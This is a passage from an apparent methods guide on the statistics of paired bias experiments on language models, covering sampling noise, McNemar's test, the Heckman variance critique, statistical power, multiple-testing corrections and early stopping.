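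*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) confirms that results vary between runs mainly when the model's choice is close. The variation was negligible for words with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

How much noise remains at temperature zero depends on where the model runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated their test at that setting with four models running on their own computer. Three never changed a decision, and the fourth did so in 2.7 percent of comparisons, down from 23.8 percent. A model on a commercial server still changed its decision in 2.3 percent. The text of the responses varies more than the decisions do. In *The Great Pretender* (2026), only 58.5 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses at temperature zero matched exactly, compared with 98.5 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. An experiment that also examines explanations should therefore check how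 much they vary, even if the decisions are stable.

Temperature zero also changes what the experiment measures. Suppose a model answers with a single word. At temperature zero, an edit that raises the probability of "approve" from 49 to 51 percent always changes the decision, while an edit that raises it from 55 to 95 percent never does. A bank that runs its model at a higher temperature would see a 2-point effect in the first case and a 40-point effect in the second, so the experiment should use the bank's temperature.

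### One answer per version or many

One answer per version is enough to test for a net effect. If the factor does nothing, noise creates discordant pairs in both directions equally often, so McNemar's test remains valid. Noise still makes a real effect harder to detect. If more files are available, it is usually best to use additional model calls to test them, because this averages out both the noise and the differences between applicants. Repeated runs become useful when the files run out or when the researcher wants to know about particular applicants.

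Ten runs on each of 100 files produce 1,000 pairs that are not independent, because one unusual file could supply ten discordant pairs. The researcher first has to reduce the runs to one result per file, for example by majority vote. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' main model, voting over five runs removed 39 percent of the noise.

But a majority vote can distort the size of an effect. If a factor raises an applicant's chance of approval from 5 to 10 percent, the chance of getting at least three approvals in five runs rises only from about 0.1 to 0.9 percent, so a five-point effect shrinks to less than one point. When the approval rate is near 50 percent, the vote exaggerates the effect instead, turning a rise from 45 to 55 percent into one from about 41 to 59 percent. Averaging the five decisions avoids both problems because the average estimates the model's actual approval rate.

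### Effects that cancel out

Opposite effects can cancel out across the files that a single model judges, just as opposite preferences cancelled out across the employers in Kline and colleagues' study. For example, a female name might help applicants for nursing jobs and hurt applicants for engineering jobs.

Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated this problem with 300 cases and one answer per version. When the factor raised the probability of a decision by 10 points in every case, McNemar's test detected it 94.4 percent of the time. When it raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test gave a significant result only 5.2 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. The discordance rates in the two simulations were similar, at 12.2 and 11.7 percent.

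Opposing effects also occur in real models. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two groups of people to save and added cues favouring one group, such as a user's stated preference. Of the statistically significant shifts, 17.7 percent went against the favoured group. Noise probably doesn't explain this, because the cues shifted the models' choices by 15 points on average, while rerunning the unedited questions shifted them by only 1.1.

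If a researcher suspects what separates the files that gain from those that lose, such as the type of job, the simplest approach is to test each group separately. Otherwise, the researcher can use the discordance formula to detect opposing effects. The researcher runs each version at least twice, measures the noise rate of each, and subtracts the average of the two noise rates from the discordance rate between versions. The difference estimates the average squared effect on a file. Squaring removes the sign, so gains and losses no longer cancel.

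Suppose the two versions in the loan experiment have an average noise rate of 4 percent. Subtracting this from the discordance rate of 10 percent leaves 6 percent. The square root of 0.06 is about 0.24, so the typical file's chance of approval shifts up or down by about 24 points, eight times the net effect. This estimate has a margin of error, and it doesn't identify the affected files. To find those, the researcher has to resample each file separately, and establishing a 10-point shift in a single borderline file can take hundreds of runs per version.

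### Using the answer probabilities

A researcher who can see the probability the model assigns to each answer doesn't need to estimate it from repeated runs. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out that checking only whether the decision changed loses a lot of information. Such a check counts an edit that raises an answer's probability from 49 to 51 percent as a change of decision, but not one that raises it from 1 to 49 percent.

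They measure the size of a change with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the possible answers. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the number of points by which the probability of "yes" rises or falls. Like the squared effect, it doesn't cancel out when the probabilities for different files move in opposite directions. But it also counts changes caused by irrelevant wording, so it needs to be compared with the changes that paraphrases produce.

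Siegel and colleagues use this distance in their correlational counterfactual test, which measures whether explanations mention the words that affect a model's answer. They insert a random word into each input, measure the total variation distance, and record whether the explanation mentions the word. The score is the correlation between distance and mention across many inputs. It is high if explanations mention influential words and omit the others, and zero if mentions are unrelated to influence.

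An earlier test counted only how often explanations failed to mention a word that had changed the answer, so a model could pass it by copying the whole input into every explanation. Siegel and colleagues found something close to this when they tested Meta's Llama 2 models. When an inserted word changed the answer, the largest model's explanations omitted it in 24.1 percent of cases on a set of common-sense questions and 29.3 percent on a set of sentence comparisons. The common-sense explanations therefore did better on the earlier test, but they often mentioned inserted words whether or not the words mattered. The correlation between a word's effect on the answer and its mention in the explanation was only 0.083 for the common-sense questions, compared with 0.411 for the sentence comparisons.

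A model can also score well on the simpler test because the edit changed few of its answers. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a version that counts every unchanged answer as a pass. If only 1 percent of answers change, the score is at least 99 percent even if no explanation mentions the edit.

Probabilities can also show the direction of an effect that is barely visible in the decisions. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B classify people as professors or nurses from short biographies. Changing the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But making a biography female consistently shifted the probabilities towards "nurse", enough to lower the probability of "professor" from 50 to about 38 percent in an evenly balanced case. For most biographies, one answer was already so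 probable that this shift rarely changed the decision.

Not all companies provide these probabilities. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) offers a version of the correlational test that uses only whether the answer changed. Scores from this version predict most of the variation in scores from the original test.

Once a reasoning model has written several paragraphs in favour of rejection, the probability that its next word is "reject" will usually be close to 100 percent. That figure doesn't measure how often the model would argue for approval if it started again. To find out, the researcher has to generate the reasoning repeatedly and count the decisions.

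### Ratings and numerical estimates

When the model gives a rating, the researcher can subtract one version's rating from the other's and average the differences across files. A paired t-test or a permutation test replaces McNemar's test. The permutation test randomly flips the signs of the differences thousands of times, which shows how often chance produces an average as large as the observed one.

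Ratings can reveal changes too small to alter a yes-or-no decision, which also makes it easier to rule out a large effect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) varied patients' race and sex, then asked models to rate each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decide whether to recommend strong opioids. It found no consistent differences. The pain ratings ruled out an average difference of more than one point. The opioid decisions in the first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, so only the ratings support the conclusion that any effect was small.

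Average ratings can still hide opposing effects, so it is worth checking whether the differences between versions vary more than those between identical submissions.

When estimates have no fixed scale, as with recommended loan amounts, a few very large numbers can dominate the average. Comparing logarithms solves much of this problem by treating a rise from $10,000 to $11,000 the same as one from $200,000 to $220,000. Another option is to count how often each version's estimate exceeds the model's median estimate for the unedited file. Extreme answers have little effect on this count, but it discards the size of the change.

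## When yes-or-no decisions mislead: the economists' variance critique

A yes-or-no decision doesn't show outsiders how close it was. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that this can make an audit study's results misleading even if the applicants match perfectly. In their argument, an employer who has no preference for either group and thinks both are equally good on average can still accept matched applications from the two groups at different rates. Which group does better depends on how strong the researcher made the applications.

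They were responding to job audits by the Urban Institute, an American research organisation. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, lists the results alongside those of a similar study in Denver. In Washington, only the white tester got the job in 46 of 241 audits, and only the Black tester in 14. The counts were 19 and 9 in Chicago, and 7 and 12 in Denver. In Heckman's view, "only a zealot" could see pervasive discrimination in these figures. That view is hard to reconcile with the Washington results, where McNemar's statistic is about 17 and the white tester was favoured more often in all five pairs. But the variance argument casts doubt even on a result this lopsided, because it describes how unequal counts could arise without discrimination.

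### How a gap arises without a preference

Suppose the employer scores each applicant by adding what the application shows, such as experience, to what it doesn't show, such as reliability. The employer calls back everyone whose total passes a threshold. Outsiders see only the yes-or-no decision, not this total, which is called a latent score.

A callback requires V + U > c, where V is the visible part, U is the unseen part and c is the threshold. A matched study makes V the same for both groups. Suppose U averages zero in both groups but varies more in one of them. If U follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the probability of a callback is Φ((V − c)/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its average.

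If V equals c, the fraction is zero and both groups have a 50 percent chance, whatever σ is. When V is below c, the fraction is negative, and a larger σ moves it up towards zero, which raises the chance of a callback. When V is above c, a larger σ moves the fraction down towards zero and lowers the chance. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, the callback rates are as follows:

| Visible qualifications | Low-variance group | High-variance group | High-variance group with a penalty of 0.25 |
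|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units below the threshold | 2.3% | 5.5% | 3.6% |
| 1 unit below | 15.9% | 21.2% | 15.9% |
| At the threshold | 50.0% | 50.0% | 42.1% |
| 1 unit above | 84.1% | 78.8% | 72.6% |
| 2 units above | 97.7% | 94.5% | 91.9% |

A weak application succeeds only if the applicant's unseen qualities are exceptionally good, and a strong one fails only if they are exceptionally bad. Both extremes are more common in the high-variance group. So even though the employer used the same threshold for everyone, a researcher who sent out applications one unit below it would find a 5.3-point preference for that group, and one who sent out applications one unit above it would find a 5.3-point preference against it.

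The last column adds real discrimination by taking 0.25 off the score of everyone in the high-variance group. With applications one unit below the threshold, both groups now get callbacks 15.9 percent of the time, so the study finds no discrimination. With applications one unit above, it finds a gap of 11.5 percentage points, of which the penalty accounts for only 6.2. Sending more applications of the same strength would only measure the misleading gap more precisely.

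Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, simulated the problem with 2,000 Black and 2,000 white applicants in each run. The simulation included no discrimination, but unseen qualities had 2.25 times the variance among white applicants as among Black applicants. The usual analysis still found an effect of about 10 percentage points against Black applicants when the applications were weak, and about 10 points in their favour when the applications were strong.

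The direction of the error depends on which group varies more and whether the applications are weak or strong by the employers' standards, and both are hard to find out. Some early theorists thought unseen qualities probably varied more among Black workers, whereas Heckman suggested that weak applications and more variation among white workers might explain the audit results. Researchers also have reasons to avoid very weak and very strong applications. Weak ones get few callbacks, and employers may assume that a very strong applicant will get a better offer elsewhere.

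The argument fits live testers more naturally than letters, because an employer who meets a tester can react to some of the qualities that the researcher didn't control. In a correspondence study, every employer sees the same page. Employers with the same threshold and the same beliefs about the two groups should therefore make the same decision, so each group's callback rate would be either 0 or 100 percent. Neumark avoids this result by supposing that firms differ in how much the unseen qualities matter to them, or that each employer guesses at those qualities. Either way, the critique applies to correspondence studies only if employers believe that one group varies more than the other and act on that belief.

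### Recovering the variance from the qualifications

Neumark proposes sending applications of different strengths. If a researcher improves the applications sent to the discriminating employer in the table from one unit below the threshold to exactly at it, the callback rate rises from 15.9 to 50 percent in the low-variance group and from 15.9 to 42.1 percent in the other.

On a normal curve, the improvement in applications moved the low-variance group from 1 standard deviation below the threshold to the threshold, and the high-variance group from 1 below to 0.2 below. The same improvement covered only 0.8 times as many standard deviations in the high-variance group, so that group's standard deviation must be 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as large. Its better applications are still 0.2 of these larger standard deviations below the threshold, so the penalty is 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25 units. The four callback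 rates are enough to calculate this penalty, even though the weaker applications alone showed no gap.

A heteroskedastic probit does the same calculation for many qualifications at once. A probit model translates acceptance rates into positions on a normal curve, and a heteroskedastic one lets the width of the curve differ between groups. The method splits the overall gap into a level effect, from a difference in how the employer scores the two groups, and a variance effect, from the difference in spread. Neumark counts only the level effect as discrimination.

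The calculation requires three assumptions. The first is that employers use a threshold rather than, for example, seeking the applicant whose skills most closely match what the job needs. The second is that the unseen qualities follow a distribution of known shape, here the normal distribution. The third is that a qualification adds the same amount to the score in both groups. This last assumption would fail if white applicants had attended better schools on average, since an employer could then infer more about them from a year of schooling. It would also fail if employers gave Black applicants less credit for a degree.

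The last assumption can be partly tested if the experiment varies several qualifications. If the groups differ only in variance, every qualification should affect the high-variance group's callbacks less, and by the same proportion. If a degree counts 0.8 times as much for that group but experience counts 1.3 times as much, the groups differ in some other way. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Neumark thinks it unlikely that the effects of many qualifications would all shrink by the same proportion for another reason. But an employer who generally distrusts one group's credentials might discount all of them by a fifth, and the method would treat this discrimination as a difference in variance.

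In Neumark's simulations, the correction removed the bias. When he violated the assumption by making qualifications count up to twice as much for white applicants, the correction still found no discrimination in simulations that had none. When discrimination was present, it got the direction right but the size wrong. These simulations set the threshold at the average level of unseen productivity, and he notes that the results are less clear-cut at other thresholds.

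### The correction applied to Emily and Greg

Few field experiments vary applicants' qualifications enough for this method, because researchers usually want all applicants to look equally good. Bertrand and Mullainathan's study is an exception. It used stronger and weaker résumés, and was designed to test whether Black workers gain less from improving their skills. For white names, callbacks rose from 8.5 percent with weaker résumés to 10.8 percent with stronger ones, but for Black names they rose only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent. In Neumark's model, the same pattern could mean that employers see more variation among Black applicants.

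These four rates are too imprecise to use on their own. The calculation above would make the standard deviation for Black applicants more than three times that for white applicants, because it divides one small difference by an even smaller one. Neumark instead used the individual details on the résumés, including degrees, experience, academic honours and special skills. His estimates of the ratio ranged from 1.15 to 1.37, and none differed significantly from 1.

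The correction strengthened the evidence of discrimination. The conventional estimate is a gap of 3.0 percentage points, but after the correction the level effect was between 5.4 and 8.6 points against Black names, and the variance effect was between 2.8 and 6.2 points in their favour. The model predicts this pattern if the résumés were weak by employers' standards and Black applicants varied more. The level effects are slopes at the average résumé. They can't be read as forecasts, because only 8 percent of applicants got a callback and the rate could not fall by 8.6 points.

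The corrected result is also much less certain than the original. The standard error was 0.6 points for the uncorrected race gap but is about 4 points for the level effect. The method has to estimate the variance ratio from differences between the effects of small résumé details, and the uncertainty in that ratio carries over into the estimate of discrimination.

### Ten studies re-examined

In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2019) applied the correction to ten studies that varied the applicants' qualifications. The six studies about jobs gave 13 estimates, all of which showed discrimination under the conventional analysis. After the correction, only six of the 13 still did. The table shows some of the changes in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The last column is the first group's standard deviation divided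 by the second group's.

| Comparison | Conventional gap | Level effect after correction | Ratio of standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern and Swedish names, Sweden | −9.5 (0.9) | −10.2 (2.4) | 1.03 |
| Gay and straight men, Cyprus | −41.0 (1.0) | −47.6 (2.9) | 1.59 |
| Chinese and native applicants, Canada | −5.3 (0.7) | −13.1 (4.6) | 1.46 |
| Pakistani and native applicants, Canada | −7.3 (0.9) | −7.6 (7.8) | 0.97 |
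| Turkish and native applicants, Belgium | −8.2 (3.4) | +4.4 (6.8) | 0.49 |
| Malay and Chinese applicants, Malaysia | −15.2 (1.8) | +24.4 (10.8) | 0.11 |

The Pakistani result counts as one of the seven that did not survive, but its estimate hardly changed, while its standard error grew almost ninefold. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, in *What Can We Know About Discrimination in America?*, thinks the weaker labour-market results substantially reflect this kind of loss of precision, and that the evidence as a whole still supports discrimination.

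That explanation doesn't cover the Belgian and Malaysian results, where the estimates changed sign and the corrected model fitted the data significantly better than the conventional one. But the Malaysian correction is hard to believe, because a ratio of 0.11 would mean that unseen qualities varied about nine times as much among Chinese applicants as among Malay ones. It seems at least as likely that employers gave the two groups different credit for the same qualifications, although the method assumes they did not.

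*Experimental Age Discrimination Evidence and the Heckman Critique* (Neumark, Burn and Button, 2016) shows how fragile a correction can be. The researchers sent out about 7,000 applications from men aged either 29 to 31 or 64 to 66. In retail sales, 20.9 percent of the younger men got a callback, compared with 14.7 percent of the older ones. After the correction, the level effect of age was 0.5 points, and the researchers concluded that the evidence of discrimination had disappeared. For security guards, the correction increased the effect from 2.8 to 5.8 points.

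However, the skills on the retail résumés barely affected callbacks, so the corrected estimate for retail is imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 points against older men to 7 points in their favour. The conventional estimate, 4.4 points against them after controlling for the other résumé details, lies well within that range. With the correction, the data neither establish nor rule out discrimination in retail sales.

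The four housing studies held up better. All seven of their estimates still showed discrimination, and most hardly changed. Neumark and Rich suggest that landlords care mainly about whether a tenant can pay, which an enquiry can state quite fully, whereas employers care about many more qualities that an application doesn't show. One of the housing studies also used applicants who varied widely, which reduces the bias because the results don't depend on a single level of quality.

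### The average employer and the labour market

Heckman points out that audits measure discrimination at the average firm, while the level of discrimination in a market depends on the marginal firm, where the last workers from a group find a job after others from the group have taken the places at less prejudiced firms. A study could therefore measure every employer's behaviour correctly and still provide little information about what workers experience.

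In Decker's example, 20 percent of firms prefer white workers, 80 percent don't care, and all workers are equally productive. If Black workers can all find jobs at the indifferent firms, they earn the same as white workers, even though an audit would find discrimination at one firm in five. There is some evidence that wages follow this logic. In *Prejudice and Wages*, Charles and Guryan (2008) compared American states and found that Black workers' relative wages were lower where the marginal white person was more prejudiced. The views of the most prejudiced people made no difference. Charles and Guryan still attributed a quarter of the racial wage gap to prejudice.

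The example also assumes that finding an indifferent firm takes no time or effort. If each application takes time and workers can't tell which firms discriminate, Black workers have to apply to more places for each offer and may settle for a lower wage. Prejudice at a minority of firms then hurts them even if they never work there.

This distinction probably matters less in an experiment on one model that a bank uses, because that model decides the real applications. It matters again when a researcher averages over several models. An average over 14 models weights each equally, but one might screen most real applications and another none. Applicants might also have fewer ways to avoid a biased model than a biased employer. If most firms in an industry buy the same screening system, someone it rejects at one firm will probably face it again at the next, and there may be no indifferent firm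 to apply to.

### What carries over to models

The economists were writing about human employers, so applying their critique to models is largely inference. But one set of model ratings can support opposite conclusions about which group the model favors, depending on the cutoff. Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the real teaching applications from 1 to 5, then counted an applicant as selected if the rating reached a cutoff. With a cutoff of 5, the model selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants. With a cutoff of 4, it selected white applicants more often, and with a cutoff of 3 the groups were nearly equal. The groups contained different people with different records, and the estimates were imprecise, so the reversal isn't evidence about the effect of a name. For their matched applications, the researchers compared average ratings, which need no cutoff.

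Even when the spread of scores is equal, a factor's effect on approvals depends on how far the files are from the threshold. If a factor adds 0.2 standard deviations to every applicant's score, it raises the approval rate by 7.9 percentage points for files at the threshold, but by only 1.3 points for files two standard deviations below it. An experiment made up of applications far below the threshold could therefore miss a factor that decides many borderline ones. The direction of the effect can reverse only if the factor also changes how much scores vary or how much qualifications count.

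A name could plausibly lead a model to give less weight to a good credit score, or to reason less consistently from one run to the next. Either would make approval rates less sensitive to the quality of the files under that name. The name would then help weak applicants and hurt strong ones, so its net effect would depend on how many of each the researcher included.

With a model, a researcher can check directly whether the direction of the effect depends on the applicant's qualifications. Kline and colleagues could not ask an employer to consider the same applicant with five different work histories, but a researcher can give a model the same loan application with credit scores of 560, 600, 640, 680 and 720, each under both names. This gives a curve of approval against credit score for each name. If one curve lies above the other throughout, the direction of the effect doesn't depend on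 the credit score. If they cross, a single net effect is misleading and the researcher should report both curves.

The researcher can also change how strict the model is, for example by telling it to interview only the top 10 percent of applicants. Unlike moving a numerical cutoff, this instruction may also change what the model looks for. The researcher can avoid this problem by asking the model to rate each applicant from 0 to 100, then applying every possible cutoff to the same ratings.

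A researcher who is using real files and doesn't want to alter their qualifications can sort them by how often the model approves the unedited version, then measure the edit's effect separately for weak and strong files. The sorting and the comparison have to use separate runs. Some files end up in the weak group because the model happened to reject them, and if that rejection also served as the baseline, the edit would appear to help them even if it did nothing.

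Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019), in *Incentivized Resume Rating*, make the related point that callbacks in field experiments reveal employers' preferences only at the threshold for calling a candidate. They ask employers for graded ratings instead. The probabilities that many models assign to "yes" and "no" are similarly graded. Suppose a name raises the probability of approval from 50 to 60 percent for one file and from 95 to 96.6 percent for another. The effect is six times larger in percentage points for the first file, but the name multiplies the odds of approval by 1.5 in both. The two effects are therefore equal when measured in log odds, a graded score with no threshold.

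When a model answers in one word, the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" removes most of the economists' difficulty. That difference sets the odds of each answer. Chance enters only when the software picks a word, and it works the same way whichever name is in the file. If the approval rate responds less to credit scores under one name, extra noise in that step can't be the cause. The model must be weighing the credit score differently, which is itself an effect of the name.

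The latent score is harder to observe when the model reasons first, because the final probability is then a poor measure of how close the decision was at the start. Rerunning the file gives its approval rate, but that rate alone can't distinguish a small shift in the average score from a change in spread. How often the reruns disagree adds no information, because it depends only on the approval rate. Repeated numerical ratings are more useful because the researcher can see whether one applicant's ratings vary more under one name than under another, instead of inferring the difference in spread from the effect of qualifications.

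Even a complete record of these scores would not show whether a name that lowers the odds of approval does so by lowering the language model's evaluation of the applicant or by raising the standard for approval. In Heckman and Siegelman's model, both change the distance between the score and the threshold, and a language model's output contains only that distance.

### Influence or discrimination

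In the example without a penalty, the high-variance group got callbacks 21.2 percent of the time and the low-variance group 15.9 percent. Their visible qualifications were the same, so group membership changed the decisions. The critique is about the employer's reason and whether to call it discrimination, not about whether the group mattered. Neumark himself makes this distinction, using the work of the econometrician Charles Manski. An experiment can estimate the effect of race on callbacks without strong assumptions, but estimating its effect on how employers value an applicant requires them.

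One of Neumark's two reasons for caring mainly about how employers value applicants is legal. He knew of no legal literature that treated decisions based on a group's variance as discriminatory. But according to Neumark and Rich, under American regulations employers are to judge people as individuals and "not on the basis of any characteristics generally attributed to the group". How much a group's members vary seems to be such a characteristic, even if no court has considered the question.

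His other reason is that the variance effect is an artifact of sending employers applicants of nearly identical quality. Among real applicants, who range from weak to strong, the advantages at one end would offset the disadvantages at the other. But they offset each other fully only if the threshold is near the average applicant, and many employers reject most applicants. If visible qualifications also vary with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold that lets through 10 percent of the low-variance group will let through 12.9 percent of the high-variance group. An employer that selective would therefore favour the high-variance group in real hiring too.

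The critique doesn't refute a finding that a model's explanations omit an influential factor, because that finding doesn't depend on how the factor influenced the decisions. If changing a sentence about religion systematically shifts a model's approvals, religion influenced those decisions, whether by changing the model's average assessment of the applicants or its uncertainty about them. In either case, an explanation that never mentions religion omits that influence.

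The critique does limit how far the result extends to other applicants and other thresholds. Claude Sonnet 4's preference for applicants from minority religions was measured on one set of loan files, using the model's own standard for approval. A bank with richer customers or a stricter policy might see a smaller preference or the opposite one. A finding of no effect also depends on the files used, because opposite effects on weak and strong applicants can cancel out.

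## How many pairs are needed, and of what kind

The invented loan experiment used 1,000 files and found a significant 3-point effect. A smaller experiment on the same model could easily have missed it. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power with a test at the 5 percent level.

For McNemar's test, the number of pairs this takes, n, depends on the net effect E and the discordance rate D:

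n = (1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − E²))² / E²

R. J. Connor published the formula in 1987, and it appears in the *power pairedproportions* manual page for the statistics program Stata. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With E = 0.03 and D = 0.10, as in the loan experiment, n is about 870.

The formula is easier to follow in counts. Of 870 pairs, about 87 will be discordant, and a 3-point effect gives one direction an expected lead of 26. If the factor did nothing, the lead would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √87, or about 9.3. Significance requires a lead of 1.96 times that, about 18. The expected lead exceeds this by 0.84 standard deviations, which leaves a 20 percent chance of falling short. (The E² under the square root is there because the lead varies slightly less when the factor has an effect. It hardly matters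 for small effects, so 7.85 × D/E² is close enough.)

| Net effect | 5% of pairs discordant | 10% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,922 pairs | 7,847 pairs | 15,695 pairs |
| 3 points | 434 | 870 | 1,742 |
| 5 points | 155 | 312 | 626 |

An experiment just large enough for the expected effect to reach significance has only a 50 percent chance of detecting it. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which two models' accuracy on 10,042 questions differed by 0.46 percentage points (p = 0.049). Detecting a true gap of that size with 80 percent power would take about twice as many questions.

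Noise raises the number of pairs needed because it adds discordant pairs without adding to the lead of one direction over the other. If a model always gives the same answer to the same file, and a factor changes 3 percent of its decisions, all in one direction, about 260 pairs are enough. If the factor instead raises every applicant's chance of approval by 3 percentage points, the number depends on how often the model gives different answers to the same file. About 760 pairs are needed at the 8.7 percent noise rate of Bellibatlu and colleagues' main model, and about 2,070 at the 23.7 percent rate of their noisiest model.

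### When pairing helps

Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016), in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies*, worked through these calculations for field audits and warn that the discordance rate is hard to guess before a study starts. Their data came from an audit that sent pairs of testers to 300 employers, with a misdemeanour arrest on one tester's record. Thirty-nine employers called back only the tester with the clean record, and 27 only the one with the arrest. That difference of 4 points is not significant (p is about 0.14), but detecting a true effect of that size with 80 percent power would take about 1,080 employers.

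The three sociologists later asked whether researchers should send both applications to the same employer. Matching in this way removes the differences between strict and lenient employers, which helps a lot if most employers treat the two applicants alike. It doesn't help if most treat them differently, as when some landlords want families and others avoid them. The sociologists' rule of thumb is to match when more than half the pairs will get the same answer, although they found exceptions when callbacks are very rare or very common.

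The exceptions arise because pairing helps only if the two decisions in a pair differ less often than decisions on two unrelated files would. When employers call back 10 percent of applicants, two unrelated decisions differ 18 percent of the time, so decisions in a matched pair must differ less than 18 percent of the time for pairing to be worthwhile.

In the loan experiment, decisions on two unrelated files would differ about 46 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the pairs. Without pairing, the researcher would need nearly 4,000 files for each version, or about 7,900 model calls instead of 1,740. Pairing almost always helps in experiments on models, because the two versions of a file are identical except for the factor being tested. Pairing would hurt only if the factor strongly helped some applicants and strongly hurt others.

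The analysis also has to use the pairing. Arcuschin and colleagues report that a third of the effects they detected have 95 percent confidence intervals that include zero, even though every one passed a much stricter McNemar's test. This is probably because the intervals were calculated as if the two sets of decisions were unrelated, which makes the intervals too wide.

### Testing many factors

If a researcher tests 50 factors at the 5 percent level and none has any effect, 2.5 of them will still come out significant on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 92 percent.

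The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so that the chance of any false positive stays below 5 percent. With 50 factors, each needs a p-value below 0.001, and the 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.29. The loan experiment would then need about 1,900 pairs instead of 870. With only the 1,000 files it has, its power would fall from 85 percent to below 40 percent. The number of pairs needed grows slowly after that. Testing 500 factors takes about 2,480 pairs per factor, about 30 percent more than testing 50.

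Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never detects fewer effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure gives a weaker guarantee that, on average, no more than 5 percent of the reported factors will be false positives. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × rank/50. That factor and all those with smaller p-values count as significant. If nine factors have p-values below 0.009, all nine pass, while Bonferroni would keep only those below 0.001. Benjamini-Hochberg is a good way to choose factors for a follow-up experiment. For a public claim that a particular model responds to applicants' religion, Bonferroni or Holm is safer, since the reader will care about that one result rather than the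 average error rate across a list.

Either way, the researcher has to decide which tests to count. Arcuschin and colleagues use a Bonferroni correction and count every factor that enters testing, including those they drop along the way. Counting only the factors that remain would make the correction too weak. Their guarantee covers one model on one task, and they ran 21 of these combinations, so up to about one combination could be expected to contain a false positive.

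*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) shows that a few significant results can mean little when a study runs many tests. It used 720 McNemar tests to compare models' scores on a knowledge test under personas that differed in sex, ethnicity or type of migrant. Five were significant, and two remained so after a Bonferroni correction within each group of personas. Chance alone could have produced as many as 36 significant results at the 5 percent level.

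A similar problem arises when each file has more than two versions and the researcher reports the range, from the lowest score to the highest. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same profiles under six kinds of names. In an earlier draft, they divided the range of the six scores by the difference between two identical runs, got about 2.4, and interpreted this as substantial disparity. But the range of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so nearly all of the ratio came from having six scores instead of two. The correct comparison is with the range of six identical runs.

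### Stopping early

Many factors turn out to have a large effect or none, and running the full sample for them is wasteful. But checking the results after every batch and stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05 raises the false-positive rate, from 5 to about 14 percent with five equally spaced checks.

O'Brien-Fleming boundaries solve this by requiring much stronger evidence at the start. At each stage, Arcuschin and colleagues stop if the p-value is below 2(1 − Φ(z/√t)), where t is the fraction of the inputs used so far and z is the critical value for the full sample. For a single test at the 5 percent level, z is 1.96, so the threshold is about 0.00009 after a quarter of the inputs, 0.006 after half and 0.05 at the end.

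Under this rule, the experiment can stop early only if the lead among discordant pairs is already as large as the final test would require. If the full experiment will produce about 100 discordant pairs, the final test requires a lead of 20. After the first 25 discordant pairs, a split of 23 to 2 is therefore enough to stop, but 22 to 3 is not. Because a lead can reach 20 and then shrink, the total false-positive rate slightly exceeds 5 percent, and the exact version of the method raises the required lead a little to compensate.

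Stopping for futility means dropping factors that have almost no chance of becoming significant. If the first 50 discordant pairs split 25 to 25, the next 50 would have to produce a lead of 20, which happens less than 1 percent of the time when the factor has no effect. Arcuschin and colleagues use simulation to estimate each factor's chance of becoming significant, based on the effect observed so far. Once a factor has at least 25 discordant pairs, they drop it if that chance is below 1 percent. This can't create false positives, but it can discard a factor with a real effect if the early pairs don't show it. Together, the two stopping rules saved about a third of the model calls.

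Early stopping also tends to exaggerate effects, because an experiment is more likely to stop when chance has inflated the estimate. The hiring effects that Arcuschin and colleagues detected early average 3.7 points, compared with 3.1 for the others. Part of that difference is probably real, since larger effects also cross the stopping boundary sooner.

These rules assume that the experiment has a planned end. A company that monitors a model indefinitely needs a test that remains valid however often the company checks the results. Kotawala found that, on a benchmark of about 12,000 questions, such a test required 2.15 times as many questions as a single test.

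### Many runs on a few names

The calculations so far treat every pair as independent. But if a researcher builds 1,000 pairs from 40 names, the 25 pairs that share a name also share any peculiarities of that name. They therefore provide less information about names in general than 25 pairs with different names would.

The design effect measures this loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of pairs per name, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation between pairs that comes from differences between names. With 25 pairs per name and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2, so the 1,000 pairs provide about as much information as 455 independent pairs.

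Adding more files for the same names soon stops helping. With 250 pairs for each of the 40 names, the 10,000 pairs are equivalent to about 743 independent pairs, and adding more could never raise this above 40/0.05, or 800. The ceiling is 100 for five names and 60 for three wordings of a prompt. Thousands of runs on five names can show precisely how a model treats those names, but they give little evidence about names in general.

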